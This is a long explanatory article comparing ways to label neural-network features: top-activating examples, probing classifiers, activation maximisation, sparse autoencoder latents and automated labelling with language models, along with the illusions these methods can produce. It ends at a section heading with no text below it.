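# Labelling the features of neural networks: top-activating examples, probing classifiers and activation maximisation compared

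## What a feature label claims, and three ways to find one

A neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output by passing lists of numbers through a series of layers. People design the layers and the training procedure, but training sets the weights, often billions of them, which determine how each intermediate number depends on the input. Because these numbers come without labels, a researcher has to add them afterwards by picking one number and writing a short description of the inputs that make it large, such as "dog faces" or "text in Arabic script". This is called feature labelling, and it is part of interpretability, the study of what networks learn and why they behave as they do. Labels help people monitor a running model for particular content, or choose which internal numbers to alter when they want to change its behaviour.

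Researchers mostly use three methods to label features. They look at the inputs that activate a part of the network most strongly (top-activating examples), train a small classifier to detect a chosen concept from the network's internal numbers (a probing classifier, or probe), or construct an artificial input that activates a chosen part as strongly as possible (activation maximisation).

### Units and their activations

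A unit is anything inside a network whose state we can read as a single number. This number is the unit's activation, written f(x) for an input x. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, count any scalar function of the network's input as a unit. The simplest unit is a neuron, which takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the previous layer and applies a non-linear function to the result. A common choice is ReLU, which turns negative values into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged.

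A language model cuts text into tokens, which are words or word pieces from a fixed vocabulary. Each token has an index that picks out one row of a large table, the embedding matrix. That row is the token's embedding, the vector that the model uses in place of the token (2,304 numbers long in Google's small model Gemma 2 2B). Every later layer computes a new vector at each token position. Suppose the input is "She deposited the cheque at the bank", with one token per word, and the unit is a neuron halfway up the model. Its activations on the seven tokens might be 0, 2.1, 0, 3.4, 0, 0 and 4.0. The last value depends on the earlier words as well as on "bank", so the same neuron could well stay at zero on "They fished from the bank". To get one number for the whole sentence, Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*,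 take the maximum over positions, here 4.0, because a unit may activate strongly on one token and not on the others.

Images work much the same way, with places instead of positions. A convolutional network applies the same small filter all over the picture, which produces a grid of activations called a channel. Vision researchers often treat the whole channel as one unit (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*). In the scene-recognition network studied in *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs* (Zhou, Khosla and colleagues, 2014), the last pooling layer has 256 channels with a 6 × 6 grid each, so a photograph gives 36 numbers per unit. If a channel responds to dogs and a dog sits in the lower left corner, a cell or two in that corner will be high and the others near zero. The value of the highest cell, or the sum of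 all cells, then serves as f(x).

A unit can also be a direction, which combines the activations of many neurons. Each neuron in a layer gets a fixed weight, and the direction's activation is the weighted sum of the neurons' activations. If three neurons have activations of 2, 0 and 1 and weights of 0.6, 0 and 0.8, the direction's activation is 1.2 + 0 + 0.8 = 2.0. Directions matter because networks often seem to store meaning along them. The classic example is word embeddings, where the vector for "king" minus "man" plus "woman" is close to the vector for "queen".

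In some parts of a network, only directions are worth labelling. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of the residual stream, the running total that each layer of a transformer (the usual design of language models) reads from and adds to. Its individual coordinates have no special role in the architecture. If one rotated the whole space and undid the rotation in the weights that follow, the model would behave identically, even though its coordinates would be entirely different. In the transformer's MLP layers, by contrast, the non-linear function acts on each neuron separately. This is some reason to expect meanings to line up with single neurons, but not a guarantee.

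### Why one neuron often has several meanings

A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. In the image network Inception v1, one neuron responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, found a neuron in a small language model that fires on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. No short label fits them, and labelling the Inception neuron "cat faces" would mislead anyone who relied on the label.

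The leading explanation is superposition, the idea that a network represents more features than it has neurons. Here, "feature" means a property of the input that the network represents, though many papers also use the word for the unit that represents it. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) gives the counting argument that not every feature can have its own neuron when there are more features than neurons. A network can instead give each feature its own direction and let the directions overlap a little.

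Elhage and colleagues showed this by training a small network to represent five features in two dimensions and then recover them. When all the features were usually present, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, it kept all five, as arrows pointing to the corners of a pentagon. If the first arrow lies along neuron 1's axis, neuron 1 has a value of 1 when only feature 1 is present, at strength 1. At the same strength, either of the two neighbouring features, 72 degrees away, gives it a value of cos 72° ≈ 0.31, and either of the remaining two gives about −0.81. So neuron 1 varies with all five features. A later non-linear step can remove the negative values and, with a threshold, the small positive ones. But if both neighbours appear together, their contributions add up to 0.62, which is why this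 arrangement works well only when features are rare. Large networks can fit in far more features this way, since the number of almost perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

It is less certain how much of this carries over to large models. Elhage and colleagues called it very unclear what to generalise from their toy models, and Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, still class superposition in language models as a hypothesis. Polysemantic neurons don't prove it, because they can arise without it. In an example from Bricken and colleagues, a model has one on/off neuron and four equally common features, A, B, C and D. Only one feature is present at a time, and each calls for a different next token. If the neuron fires on A alone, the model predicts A's token perfectly and otherwise spreads its probability evenly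 over three tokens, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3 ≈ 0.82. If it fires on both A and B, the model always splits its probability between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2 ≈ 0.69. Training therefore favours the polysemantic neuron, even though the model has no superposition.

### Why many researchers label the latents of sparse autoencoders

If meanings lie along directions, someone has to find the directions. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that researchers train on the activations of the first. It takes an activation vector h and computes a much longer vector z = ReLU(Eh + b), then rebuilds the original as ĥ = Dz + c. Training adjusts the matrices E and D and the offsets b and c to make

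‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₘ)

small on average. The first term rewards an accurate copy. The second charges for every active entry of z, at a price λ, which pushes most entries to zero on any given input. Each entry of z is a latent, and it is a unit like any other, with f(x) equal to its value on input x. The hope is that an autoencoder forced to describe each activation with a few entries out of thousands will settle on entries that have one meaning apiece.

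Bricken and colleagues tried this on a layer of 512 neurons and studied 4,096 latents in detail. One latent responds to Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the latent is active. The neuron that tracks this latent most closely fires on a mixture of non-English languages, so a researcher reading neurons one by one would have missed the Arabic feature. According to Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components*, a human evaluator rated the latents as much more interpretable than the neurons, without knowing which was which.

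More recently, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, built artificial activations out of 3,200 known features, most of them rare. Three of the four SAE designs they tested recovered only 7 to 9% of the features while reproducing about 71% of the variance; the fourth recovered 43%. They also trained SAEs on real language models with some components held at or near random values. These scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained ones. A latent with a convincing label may therefore not be a building block of the network's own computation. The label can still be accurate, because even a random direction is a unit with its own pattern of firing.

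Researchers have also become interested in neurons again. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as SAE latents, and that about a hundred neurons are enough to control a model's behaviour on subject–verb agreement. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) goes further and looks for groups of neurons that support recurring behaviours. Anyone labelling units today may work with neurons or SAE latents, and the three methods apply to both.

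### What a label asserts

A label is a hypothesis about f over all inputs, including those nobody has examined. Oikarinen and colleagues describe it as a human-readable approximation of the function from input to activation. They give the example of a unit that fires on dogs and cats but no other animal. The label "dog" misses the cats, while "animal" covers every firing but also includes bears, on which the unit does not fire. A good label has to be right about when the unit does not fire as well as when it does, and label recall and label precision measure these separately. A label can also fit strong activations better than weak ones. When the Arabic-script latent is barely active, only 25% of the tokens are Arabic script, compared with 98% above an activation of 5.

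The labels discussed so far describe what makes a unit fire. A label can also describe what the unit does to the output once it fires, and the two descriptions may not match. Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe a unit in a language model that fires mainly on sentences about business and financial competition. Amplifying it makes the model produce text about war. Together, these findings suggest phrases like "trade war" and "bidding war", which neither finding would suggest alone.

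They tested each label against both the unit's inputs and its outputs. In the input test, a language model wrote some sentences that should activate the unit according to its label and some neutral ones, and the label passed if the first set produced the higher mean activation. In the output test, they amplified the unit while the model continued open-ended prompts such as "I think", did the same for two randomly chosen units, and had a judge model pick the set of texts that matched the label. Labels written from top-activating examples generally did better on the input test and worse on the output test than labels written from the tokens that the unit promotes. On one set of Gemma 2 latents, labels from top-activating examples passed the output test 49.2% of the time, compared with 56.5% for labels read off the unit's weights on the vocabulary and a third for guessing. A good description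 of a unit's inputs may therefore not describe the effects of using it to steer a model. The two do sometimes agree; for example, amplifying the Arabic-script latent makes Arabic script more likely.

### Three questions about a unit

With top-activating examples, the researcher starts from a unit and finds the real inputs that activate it most. The researcher runs the network over a large collection of texts or pictures and sorts them by the unit's activation, f(x). A person or a language model then examines the top entries and writes down what they have in common. Real inputs are easy to understand, but the method can only find what the collection contains.

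To use a probe, a researcher chooses a concept, such as "this sentence is in the past tense", and tests whether a layer's activations carry it by training a small classifier on the activations from inputs with known answers. For a yes-or-no concept, a linear probe is a weighted sum of the activations, w·h + b, with a cut-off. The weights w define a direction, which is the unit being labelled, and the chosen concept is its label. That label may not be justified, because a classifier can learn a task from activations that the network never uses for it, or learn the task largely through its own training. Selectivity, the probe's accuracy on the task minus its accuracy on randomly assigned labels, is a check on the second problem.

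Activation maximisation also starts from an unlabelled unit, but it searches all possible inputs, not only real ones, for the input x that maximises the unit's activation f(x). The search usually puts some limit on x, since otherwise raising a picture's contrast could increase the activation without end. Activation maximisation can separate properties that always occur together in a collection. *ADAPT* (Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins, 2025) gives the example of a topic that appears in only one language, where real examples cannot show whether the unit responds to the topic or the language. However, the input found by the search may not look like anything a person would recognise.

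### Where the methods come from

*Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network* (Erhan, Bengio and colleagues, 2009), the oldest of the three papers usually credited, introduced activation maximisation. Erhan and colleagues first considered looking at the inputs with the highest activations. They saw difficulties in deciding how many inputs to keep and working out what those inputs share, so they optimised the input instead.

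Looking at real images still became popular. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013) displayed the nine strongest activations of each channel next to the image patches that caused them. Zhou and colleagues showed crowd workers the 60 top image segments for each unit and asked them to name the common theme. In each layer, about 60% of the units received a theme that fitted more than three quarters of their images. Many units deep in the network responded to particular objects, although the network was trained only on scene categories such as "bedroom" or "art gallery".

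The term "probe" comes from *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016), which compares probes to thermometers placed throughout a network. Language researchers were training similar classifiers by 2015. On the image network ResNet-50, Alain and Bengio's probes for the object category were wrong 99% of the time when given raw pixels and 31% of the time at the last block of layers.

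## Labelling a unit from its top-activating examples

Naming the theme in a unit's top examples, as crowd workers did for Zhou and colleagues, is the last step in labelling the unit. Someone must first choose a collection of inputs, run the network on it and decide which inputs to show, and both choices can change the label.

### Collecting the examples

Researchers first choose a corpus of inputs, usually text that resembles the model's training data. *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) labelled the neurons of a chat model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, so its corpus combined a million chat conversations with 10 billion tokens of web pages.

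The match between corpus and model matters most for units that rarely fire, because this method cannot label a unit that never fires on the corpus. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, ran Google's Gemma 2 9B over 10 million tokens of web text and recorded the activations of sparse autoencoders with about 131,000 latents each. On average, 15% of the latents never fired, and 30% fired no more than 200 times. On the Pile, a corpus closer to the training data, only 1% never fired.

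The next step is to run the model and store the activations. Ten million tokens times 131,000 latents is 1.3 trillion numbers, but fewer than 60 latents are active on any one token, so storing only the non-zero values leaves at most 600 million. Neurons are less sparse, so it is easier to keep a running list of each neuron's highest values. Choi and colleagues also kept the lowest values, because neurons in Llama can have negative activations. One neuron they studied has its highest activations on phrases such as "east coast" and its lowest on places in the Pacific Northwest.

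A unit's top-activating texts may include duplicates, because the web is full of repeated licence notices and product descriptions. If eight of the top ten texts are copies of one page, the reader has only three distinct examples. *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion* (2026) allows only one excerpt per document. This doesn't remove copies of the same notice on different sites, so it also helps to compare the excerpts themselves.

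Each remaining text must be cut to a window around the peak, the token with the highest activation. Most language models read from left to right, so only the peak token and the text before it can have caused the activation. The text after it can still help show what the model was about to predict. Paulo and colleagues used windows of 32 tokens and found that changing the length had little effect on label quality. Short windows leave room for more examples, but they omit the cause when a unit responds to something much earlier in the text.

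The last step before reading the windows is to rank them by peak activation. For images, *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* (2026) ranks whole images, then tries either covering the parts of each one where the latent is inactive or overlaying a heatmap, to show the labeller which parts activate the latent.

### Top examples, weaker examples and silent ones

Projects have used anywhere from five to 40 examples, and the number doesn't seem to matter much. Paulo and colleagues got slightly better labels by showing more. *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023), the first large automated project, used the top five excerpts. According to *Neuropsychology and Explainability of AI* (2024), which reuses that project's data, adding more excerpts brought no significant gain, and adding weaker ones lowered the scores.

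Paulo and colleagues came to a different view of weaker examples. They compared labels written from top examples with labels written from examples across the whole range of activations, and tested each label by having a language model use it to sort texts that activate the latent from texts that don't. Guessing would give an accuracy of 0.5. For one latent, the top examples gave a label about buffers, meaning things that separate or protect, which scored 0.74. Examples from the whole range showed that the latent also fires on "buff" and on the name "Buffy", and the label written from them scored 0.93. For another latent, the top examples gave the better label. It was about food and leftovers and scored 0.89, while the wider sample gave a vague label about words near prepositions and articles, which scored 0.54.

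Across more than 500 latents, labels written from the wider sample did better on average. Labels written from top examples were good at ruling out texts that did not activate the latent, but they missed many of the weaker activations. Bills and colleagues may have reached a different result partly because they often scored labels on a mixture of top and random excerpts, which favours labels written from top excerpts. They also labelled neurons rather than latents, and the weaker activations of a polysemantic neuron may have little in common.

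Weak activations of SAE latents carry information. In *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) took four texts that activate a latent to a similar degree, added one that doesn't activate it, and tried to pick out the added text themselves. They were right 65% of the time overall and 78% of the time for the strongest activations, against 20% for guessing. Accuracy was lowest for the weakest activations but still well above chance. A sensible approach is to write one label from the top examples and another from the whole range of activations, then keep whichever does better on new texts.

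Some researchers also show inputs on which the unit is silent. *From Activation to Intervention* (2026) tests explanations of image latents with and without the images that activate them least. Silent examples help to show where a label stops applying, provided that they closely resemble the activating ones. In *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026), an expert examined a latent that fires on words beginning with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford". It appears to skip "state", on which a different latent fires. Nobody could learn this from the first latent's activating examples, or from random silent texts that don't contain "state". Paulo and colleagues suggest finding similar but silent examples by taking texts that activate latents with similar directions.

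### Reading, writing and testing

The reader looks for what the peak tokens or their contexts have in common, preferably before seeing anyone else's label. One of the three experts in the study by Kim and colleagues read a summary of machine-written labels first, and later had to reverse three judgements. For one latent, the expert read "missing", looked for that idea, found few matches and rejected the labels. On a second look, the expert saw that the examples did fit, because they expressed the idea in paraphrases such as "citation omitted". The two experts who began with the examples did not have this problem.

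Researchers then test the finished label by using it to predict the unit's activations on texts they didn't use to write it. Choi and colleagues split their corpus into three equal parts, wrote labels from one part and tested them on the others. They included random texts in the test because a very broad label would otherwise look accurate. For each latent, EleutherAI, a research group, has used five texts that activate it at different levels and 20 random texts that don't activate it.

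*SAEExplainer* (2026) checks labels with newly written texts, much as Gur-Arieh and colleagues did in their input test. On Neuronpedia, a public website of units and their labels, one latent had a label about instructions for web development, but texts written from that label did not activate it. Texts written from a narrower label, which named the programming language Dart and some of its components, did. Another latent was labelled "third-person singular verbs" but responds to the word "Hates" in film titles.

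### A worked example

The unit and all the numbers in this example are invented for illustration. The peak token is in italics.

| Excerpt | Activation |
| --- | --- |
| Passengers heard that the 9.40 flight was *delayed* | 9.6 |
| Our connecting flight was badly *delayed* | 9.3 |
| Because of the snow, all trains to Leeds are *delayed* | 8.9 |
| The departure board still showed our train as *delayed* | 8.8 |
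| The ferry is running forty minutes *late* | 8.4 |

An obvious first label is "delays to flights, trains and ferries", which fits all five excerpts. A researcher who looked only at these excerpts would probably accept it. The next table adds three excerpts from the middle of the activation range and three that do not activate the unit.

| Excerpt | Activation |
| --- | --- |
| With two jurors ill, the trial was *postponed* | 4.7 |
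| The launch of the new phone has *slipped* | 4.1 |
| Her essay arrived three days *late* | 3.6 |
| On the icy step he *slipped* | 0 |
| The 9.40 flight to Oslo was full | 0 |
| The ferry arrived ten minutes early | 0 |

Trials and essays have nothing to do with transport, so the first label is too narrow. The excerpts that don't activate the unit show that the word "slipped" isn't enough, and neither is a flight or an unexpected arrival time. A better label is "something happening later than planned, most strongly in transport".

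The two labels predict different responses to the new text "The bridge should have opened in May but is still closed". If the unit fires on it, that supports the revised label. If it does not fire, the unit may need an explicit word for lateness, and the label needs another revision. A text such as "He was born in the late 1950s" is also worth testing, because a unit that simply detects the word "late" would fire on it, whereas both labels predict no firing.

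### One model explains and another simulates

Reading examples takes time. The experts in the study by Kim and colleagues needed 45 to 56 seconds per latent, on average, just to judge whether existing labels fitted. At that speed, checking an autoencoder with 16,384 latents would take more than 200 hours.

Bills and colleagues, then at OpenAI, handed both the writing and the testing to GPT-4. They set out to label all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL, an older and much smaller model, in four steps:

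1. They ran GPT-2 XL over a large set of texts and recorded every neuron's activation on every token.
2. For each neuron, GPT-4 received the top five excerpts, each 64 tokens long according to *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026). Every token came with its activation, rescaled to run from 0 to 10. GPT-4 then wrote a short explanation.
3. GPT-4 started afresh as a simulator. It saw only the explanation and some other excerpts, and predicted the neuron's activation on each token. The prediction is an average weighted by probability, so if the simulator gives a 75% chance to 8 and a 25% chance to 4, the simulated activation is 7.
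4. The score is the correlation between simulated and real activations, which is 1 if they rise and fall in perfect proportion and about 0 if they are unrelated.

The average score was only about 0.15. A little over 1,000 neurons, or 0.3%, had explanations that scored at least 0.8, and OpenAI's post of the same title calls most of these neurons "not very interesting". GPT-4's explanations were worse than those written by people. Scores improved when GPT-4 generated possible counterexamples and revised its explanation using the neuron's activations on them.

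Many of the low scores probably came from using neurons as the units. Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, describe an experiment in which Bills and colleagues started from random directions in one layer. They alternated between writing an explanation for a direction and adjusting the direction to match the simulated activations more closely. The resulting directions scored 0.72 on average, and the layer's neurons scored 0.15. The comparison favours the directions, because the procedure adjusted them to raise this score, but it shows that a layer with poorly explained neurons can contain directions that are easy to describe.

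### Labelling latents by the million

Sparse autoencoders supplied such directions in huge numbers, and Paulo and colleagues built an open-source pipeline, Delphi, to label them. For each latent, they give the explainer model (Llama 3.1 70B) 40 excerpts of 32 tokens, with the activating tokens in special brackets and a list of their activations after each excerpt. They instruct the model to write a short description, to ignore uninformative examples and not to list several possible interpretations.

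Paulo and colleagues put the cost of writing labels at $200 per million latents. They estimate that testing the labels would cost about $5,900 per million latents if Llama sorted 100 texts for each one, and at least $36,000 using simulation in the style of Bills and colleagues. On a smaller scale, *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) reports spending $5 on labels for 540 latents and $45 on scoring them.

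Asking the explainer to reason step by step did not make the labels significantly better, and leaving out the activation values lowered median accuracy in the sorting test only from 0.74 to 0.73. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a stronger model, did not write much better labels than Llama, and both did about as well as a person.

Choi and colleagues improved labels more by generating many for each neuron and keeping the best. For each neuron in Llama 3.1 8B, their explainer model wrote 25 candidates, each based on 10 to 20 of the top excerpts, and a small simulator model scored the candidates on other texts. They illustrate this with five candidates for a neuron whose excerpts included English in capital letters, Russian, Italian and a software bug report. The label "Specific terms related to technical information or official documentation" scored 0.01, while one describing "word fragments" such as "ab",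 "stab" and "LAB" scored 0.86. Their labels scored 0.61 on average, compared with 0.55 for labels written by people. At about $0.046 per neuron, labelling all 458,752 neurons would cost about $21,000.

### Practice in 2025 and 2026

The basic procedure has changed little, although the explainers have improved and researchers differ over what to show them. *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion* uses 16 top excerpts in Delphi's format, with Claude Sonnet 5 as the explainer. On Neuronpedia, some explainers receive the peak tokens, the tokens that follow them and the tokens the unit promotes in the output. Kim and colleagues drew five examples from each quarter of the activation range and compared labels from three language models, treating agreement as a sign of reliability. *SAEVerbalizer* (Meng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) skips the examples and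 trains a model to write labels directly from the latents' directions.

Better explainers can't help when the examples have no common theme. In the study by Kim and colleagues, three experts each gave a final verdict on about 100 latents at most, and a classifier extended their verdicts to the rest of the 16,384. This method classed 45 to 51% of the latents as well explained and most of the others as having no coherent pattern. These figures are rough because the experts judged so few latents and the classifier was often unreliable.

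The results also depend on which activating examples are sampled. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) labelled the same latents several times, using a different random sample each time. In Pythia-160M, a small model, the choice of sample accounted for 59% of the variation in simulation scores, and the type of autoencoder for less than 7%. The ten best-scoring latents from one sample overlapped with the ten best from another about as much as chance would predict. Their corpora had only 320,000 tokens each, so a larger scan might give steadier results. When publishing labels, it is still worth following their advice to state the corpus, the number of examples and how they were chosen, the number of separate samples and the explainer model.

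### Why researchers often start with this method

One pass over the corpus collects examples for every unit. Paulo and colleagues processed 10 million tokens, and that pass could collect examples for 131,000 latents as easily as for one. A researcher who doubts a label can recheck the stored examples without running the model again.

With real examples, researchers also do not have to guess in advance what the unit might respond to. Few people would have thought to look for a neuron that fires on the fragment "ab" in several languages, or a latent for "Hates" in film titles. However, the top examples may be misleading about what the unit responds to overall.

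## How top-activating examples mislead

Top-activating examples can suggest a clear label that no longer fits when the researcher changes the corpus. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, found this in BERT, an older language model from Google. BERT's last layer computes a vector of 768 numbers at the marker before each sentence, and they treated each number as a neuron.

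The top-activating sentences for neuron 221 differed between datasets. In questions from the website Quora, they were about the meaning of songs, such as "Mad World". In Wikipedia passages, they were about dated events, including a pilot ramming a German bomber on 15 September 1940. In online novels, they were about characters taking things out of a briefcase, a pocket or a coat. A researcher who had only the Quora questions would have labelled the neuron "song titles" and seen nothing in the top examples to contradict that label.

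### Neurons against random directions

To find out how common this was, Bolukbasi and colleagues used 624,712 sentences from the three corpora above and a random sample of English Wikipedia. Annotators looked at ten sentences at a time and noted any property of content or form that several of the sentences shared. Each set contained either a neuron's top sentences, the top sentences for a random direction, or sentences drawn at random. Two annotators judged each set, knowing which corpus it came from but not which kind of set it was.

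| Source of the ten sentences | Both annotators found a pattern | Annotators disagreed | Sentences fitting a pattern, on average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 25 neurons | 80% | 8% | 6.80 |
| 33 random directions | 82% | 18% | 6.89 |
| 29 random sets | 14% | 38% | 5.05 |

Annotators rarely found patterns in random sets of sentences, which means the patterns they found in the top sentences were real. But the top sentences for a random direction had as much in common as those for a neuron, so a pattern is no evidence that the unit has a special role in the model. The patterns also changed with the corpus, and annotators found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron across the four corpora.

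The tie between neurons and random directions is less surprising given that these "neurons" are coordinates of the residual stream, where the architecture gives single coordinates no special role. Neurons inside an MLP layer, or SAE latents, might do better than random directions.

### Why a random direction looks meaningful

BERT gives similar sentences similar vectors, so sentences on one subject form a cluster. The top ten sentences for a direction are those furthest along it, and they often come from the same cluster.

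This invented example uses two coordinates instead of 768. In one corpus, questions about songs lie around the point (4, 1) and questions about maths around (1, 3). A random direction with weights 0.8 and 0.6 gives the songs an activation of about 3.8 and the maths about 2.6, so the top ten examples are all about songs. In a second corpus, sentences about battles lie around (2, 4) and sentences about villages around (3, 0). The same direction gives them activations of about 4.0 and 2.4, so its label becomes "battles". The direction was chosen at random, yet its top examples share a topic in each corpus, and the same would be true of almost any other direction.

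Real corpora do lie in different regions. Bolukbasi and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the sentence vectors, and it could usually tell which corpus a sentence came from. They distinguish three ways in which a concept can appear in the space:

- A global concept has a direction that works everywhere. From any starting point, moving that way leads to more sentences with the concept.
- A dataset-level concept also has a direction, but it works only in the region where one corpus lies.
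- A local concept is a cluster with no direction of its own. Maths sentences may lie close together although no direction leads steadily towards more maths.

Top examples look much the same in all three cases. To tell the cases apart, Bolukbasi and colleagues sorted each of four corpora by a neuron's activation, split it into fifths and checked whether the frequency of a given word rose or fell steadily from one fifth to the next. By chance, this would happen for one in 60 neuron-word pairs. It happened for 23 to 30% of pairs within a single corpus, but for only 1.9% in all four. That is still far more than the one in 13 million or so expected by chance if the corpora were independent. Global directions therefore exist, but most of the trends in one corpus did not carry over to the rest. Common words such as "can", "is" and "are" had the most such trends.

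Unusual sentences add to the problem. One question about a Snoop Dogg lyric was in the top ten for 56 neurons, and the most outlying 1% of Quora sentences filled 48% of all top-ten places. It helps to check whether a unit's top examples also rank among the top examples for many other units. Outliers don't fully explain the illusion, which remained after the researchers removed the most outlying 10% of sentences. Annotators also differed a great deal, with one reporting 0.56 patterns per direction and another 1.6.

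### Does the illusion persist for SAE latents?

Korznikov and colleagues tested three variants of partly random sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which scored almost as well as trained ones. The encoder of an SAE determines when a latent fires, and the decoder determines what the latent adds to the reconstruction. Two of the variants fix or restrict only the decoder, so training can still affect which inputs activate each latent. One of these two scored 0.88, compared with 0.90 for the fully trained SAE of the same design.

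The third variant fixes the encoder at random values. It is the closest match to the random directions in BERT, because each latent is a random direction with a trained threshold. Only about 30% of these latents had labels that scored above 0.7, where guessing gives 0.5. The labels were tested on texts from the whole activation range, which is a harder test than finding a theme in ten top sentences. Some random directions have good labels, but trained latents have them much more often.

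Other evidence favours latents over neurons. *Scaling Monosemanticity*, a study of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, compared random samples of 50 neurons and 50 latents by hand. It found that the neurons were significantly harder to interpret and typically fired in several unrelated contexts.

*Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (2026) points out that many latents may fit the same description, so even an accurate label may not identify a single latent. A researcher who searches a database for "legal text" and finds one latent shouldn't assume it is the only one.

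### Networks that have learned nothing

A random-network control replaces the weights of the whole model. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) did this to Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. In one version, they replaced every weight with random noise of the same mean and variance as the original weights. They then trained SAEs on the activations and had a language model label the latents. To score each label, they gave a model texts with some tokens marked and had it use the label to judge whether the right tokens were marked.

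In the largest model Heap and colleagues tested, the scores for trained and random networks overlapped. As a further control, they fed the trained network a fresh random vector for every token, so that a word no longer had a consistent embedding. With these inputs, the scores fell almost to chance.

A likely reason is that a random network still preserves some of its input's structure. The word "river" always enters as the same vector, and an SAE latent can pick it out several layers later. The label "the word 'river'" would then be correct but would not describe anything the network had learned. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each latent's activation was spread across tokens. In trained networks the spread grew with depth, while in random ones most latents stayed tied to one or a few tokens. The random-network control is therefore most useful for single-word labels. The scores separated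 trained from random networks better in small models than in large ones.

Testing a label on another corpus does not show whether the model uses the unit. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) treats that as a separate causal question, to be tested by changing the unit and observing the output. Paulo and colleagues ran this kind of test on SAE latents and on random directions. The effects of the SAE latents were easier to explain in later layers, but those of the random directions were uninterpretable even there.

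### The top of the range differs from the middle

A label can fit a unit's strongest activations and few of its weaker ones. *CLIP-Dissect* (2022), which labels image units automatically, compared its labels with images sampled from further down the activation ranking. The labels fitted the top 0.1% of images quite well. Images from the top 1% and 5% often showed something other than what the label described, although labels for simple properties such as colour still fitted better.

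Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, measured how much a labeller misses by looking only at top-activating examples. They set each channel of the image network ResNet-50 to zero and recorded how the network's accuracy and loss changed on each of 50,000 images. On average, the 15 images that activated a channel most accounted for 0.26% of its total effect. The top tenth of images accounted for 31%, and the top half for 77%. An image in the top 15 matters about nine times as much as an average one, but a labeller who sees only those 15 misses the images that account for more than 99% of the channel's effect. Channel 136, for example, responds most strongly to snow and skiing, and less strongly to dog-like animals.

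Top-activating examples can miss concepts that a unit responds to at lower activations, and this seems to be common in image networks. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (2023) examined 128 units by hand and classed about 85% as polysemantic across their full range of activations. An earlier study by Mu and Andreas had put the figure at 31% for the highest activations alone. In language models, *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) found some neurons whose low, middle and high activations are associated with different concepts, and others where the concepts overlap completely.

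A label that fits the top examples but not examples from the middle of the activation range is a sign that the top examples are misleading. Researchers can address this by sampling every part of the range and, if necessary, writing more than one label. Oikarinen and Weng instead explain a feature with a weighted sum of concepts. One of their explanations begins 2.78 × snowmobile + 2.60 × ski + 1.97 × sled, where each word stands for the probability that the image contains that thing. The sum predicts an activation for any image, so a researcher can check it over the whole range.

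### Two properties always occur together

If a corpus covers the Olympics only in English, the top examples cannot show whether a unit responds to the Olympics in other languages. Karne (2026), in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, tested this with Serbian, which people write in both the Latin and the Cyrillic alphabet. Converting a text between the two changes the letters but not the words.

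Karne took 300 sentences and looked for latents in Gemma 3 27B that fired on both the English original and a Russian paraphrase. The test used latents whose Neuronpedia labels described content, such as "Olympic athletes", so a latent with an accurate label should fire on the same sentence in any language. At layer 53, the latents failed to fire on 7.3% of English paraphrases, 15.4% of Russian originals, 25.6% of Serbian sentences in Latin script and 34.6% of those in Cyrillic. The "Olympic athletes" latent missed the Cyrillic version of a sentence about a Polish skier.

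The measured gap between English and Serbian is probably too large, because Karne chose latents that fired on English and Russian. This selection can't explain the gap between the two Serbian scripts. Karne also counted a latent as active only if it fired on the last token of the sentence, so some latents counted as inactive may have fired earlier.

A manual check found that the labels largely fitted their own top examples, so rereading those examples would not have revealed the problem. A researcher can reveal it by changing one property of a text while keeping the others the same, for example by translating it, changing its script or paraphrasing it, and then running the model again. Paraphrasing alone can be enough to reveal it. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* that rare latents often stop firing when the wording changes.

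### The cause lies before the peak token

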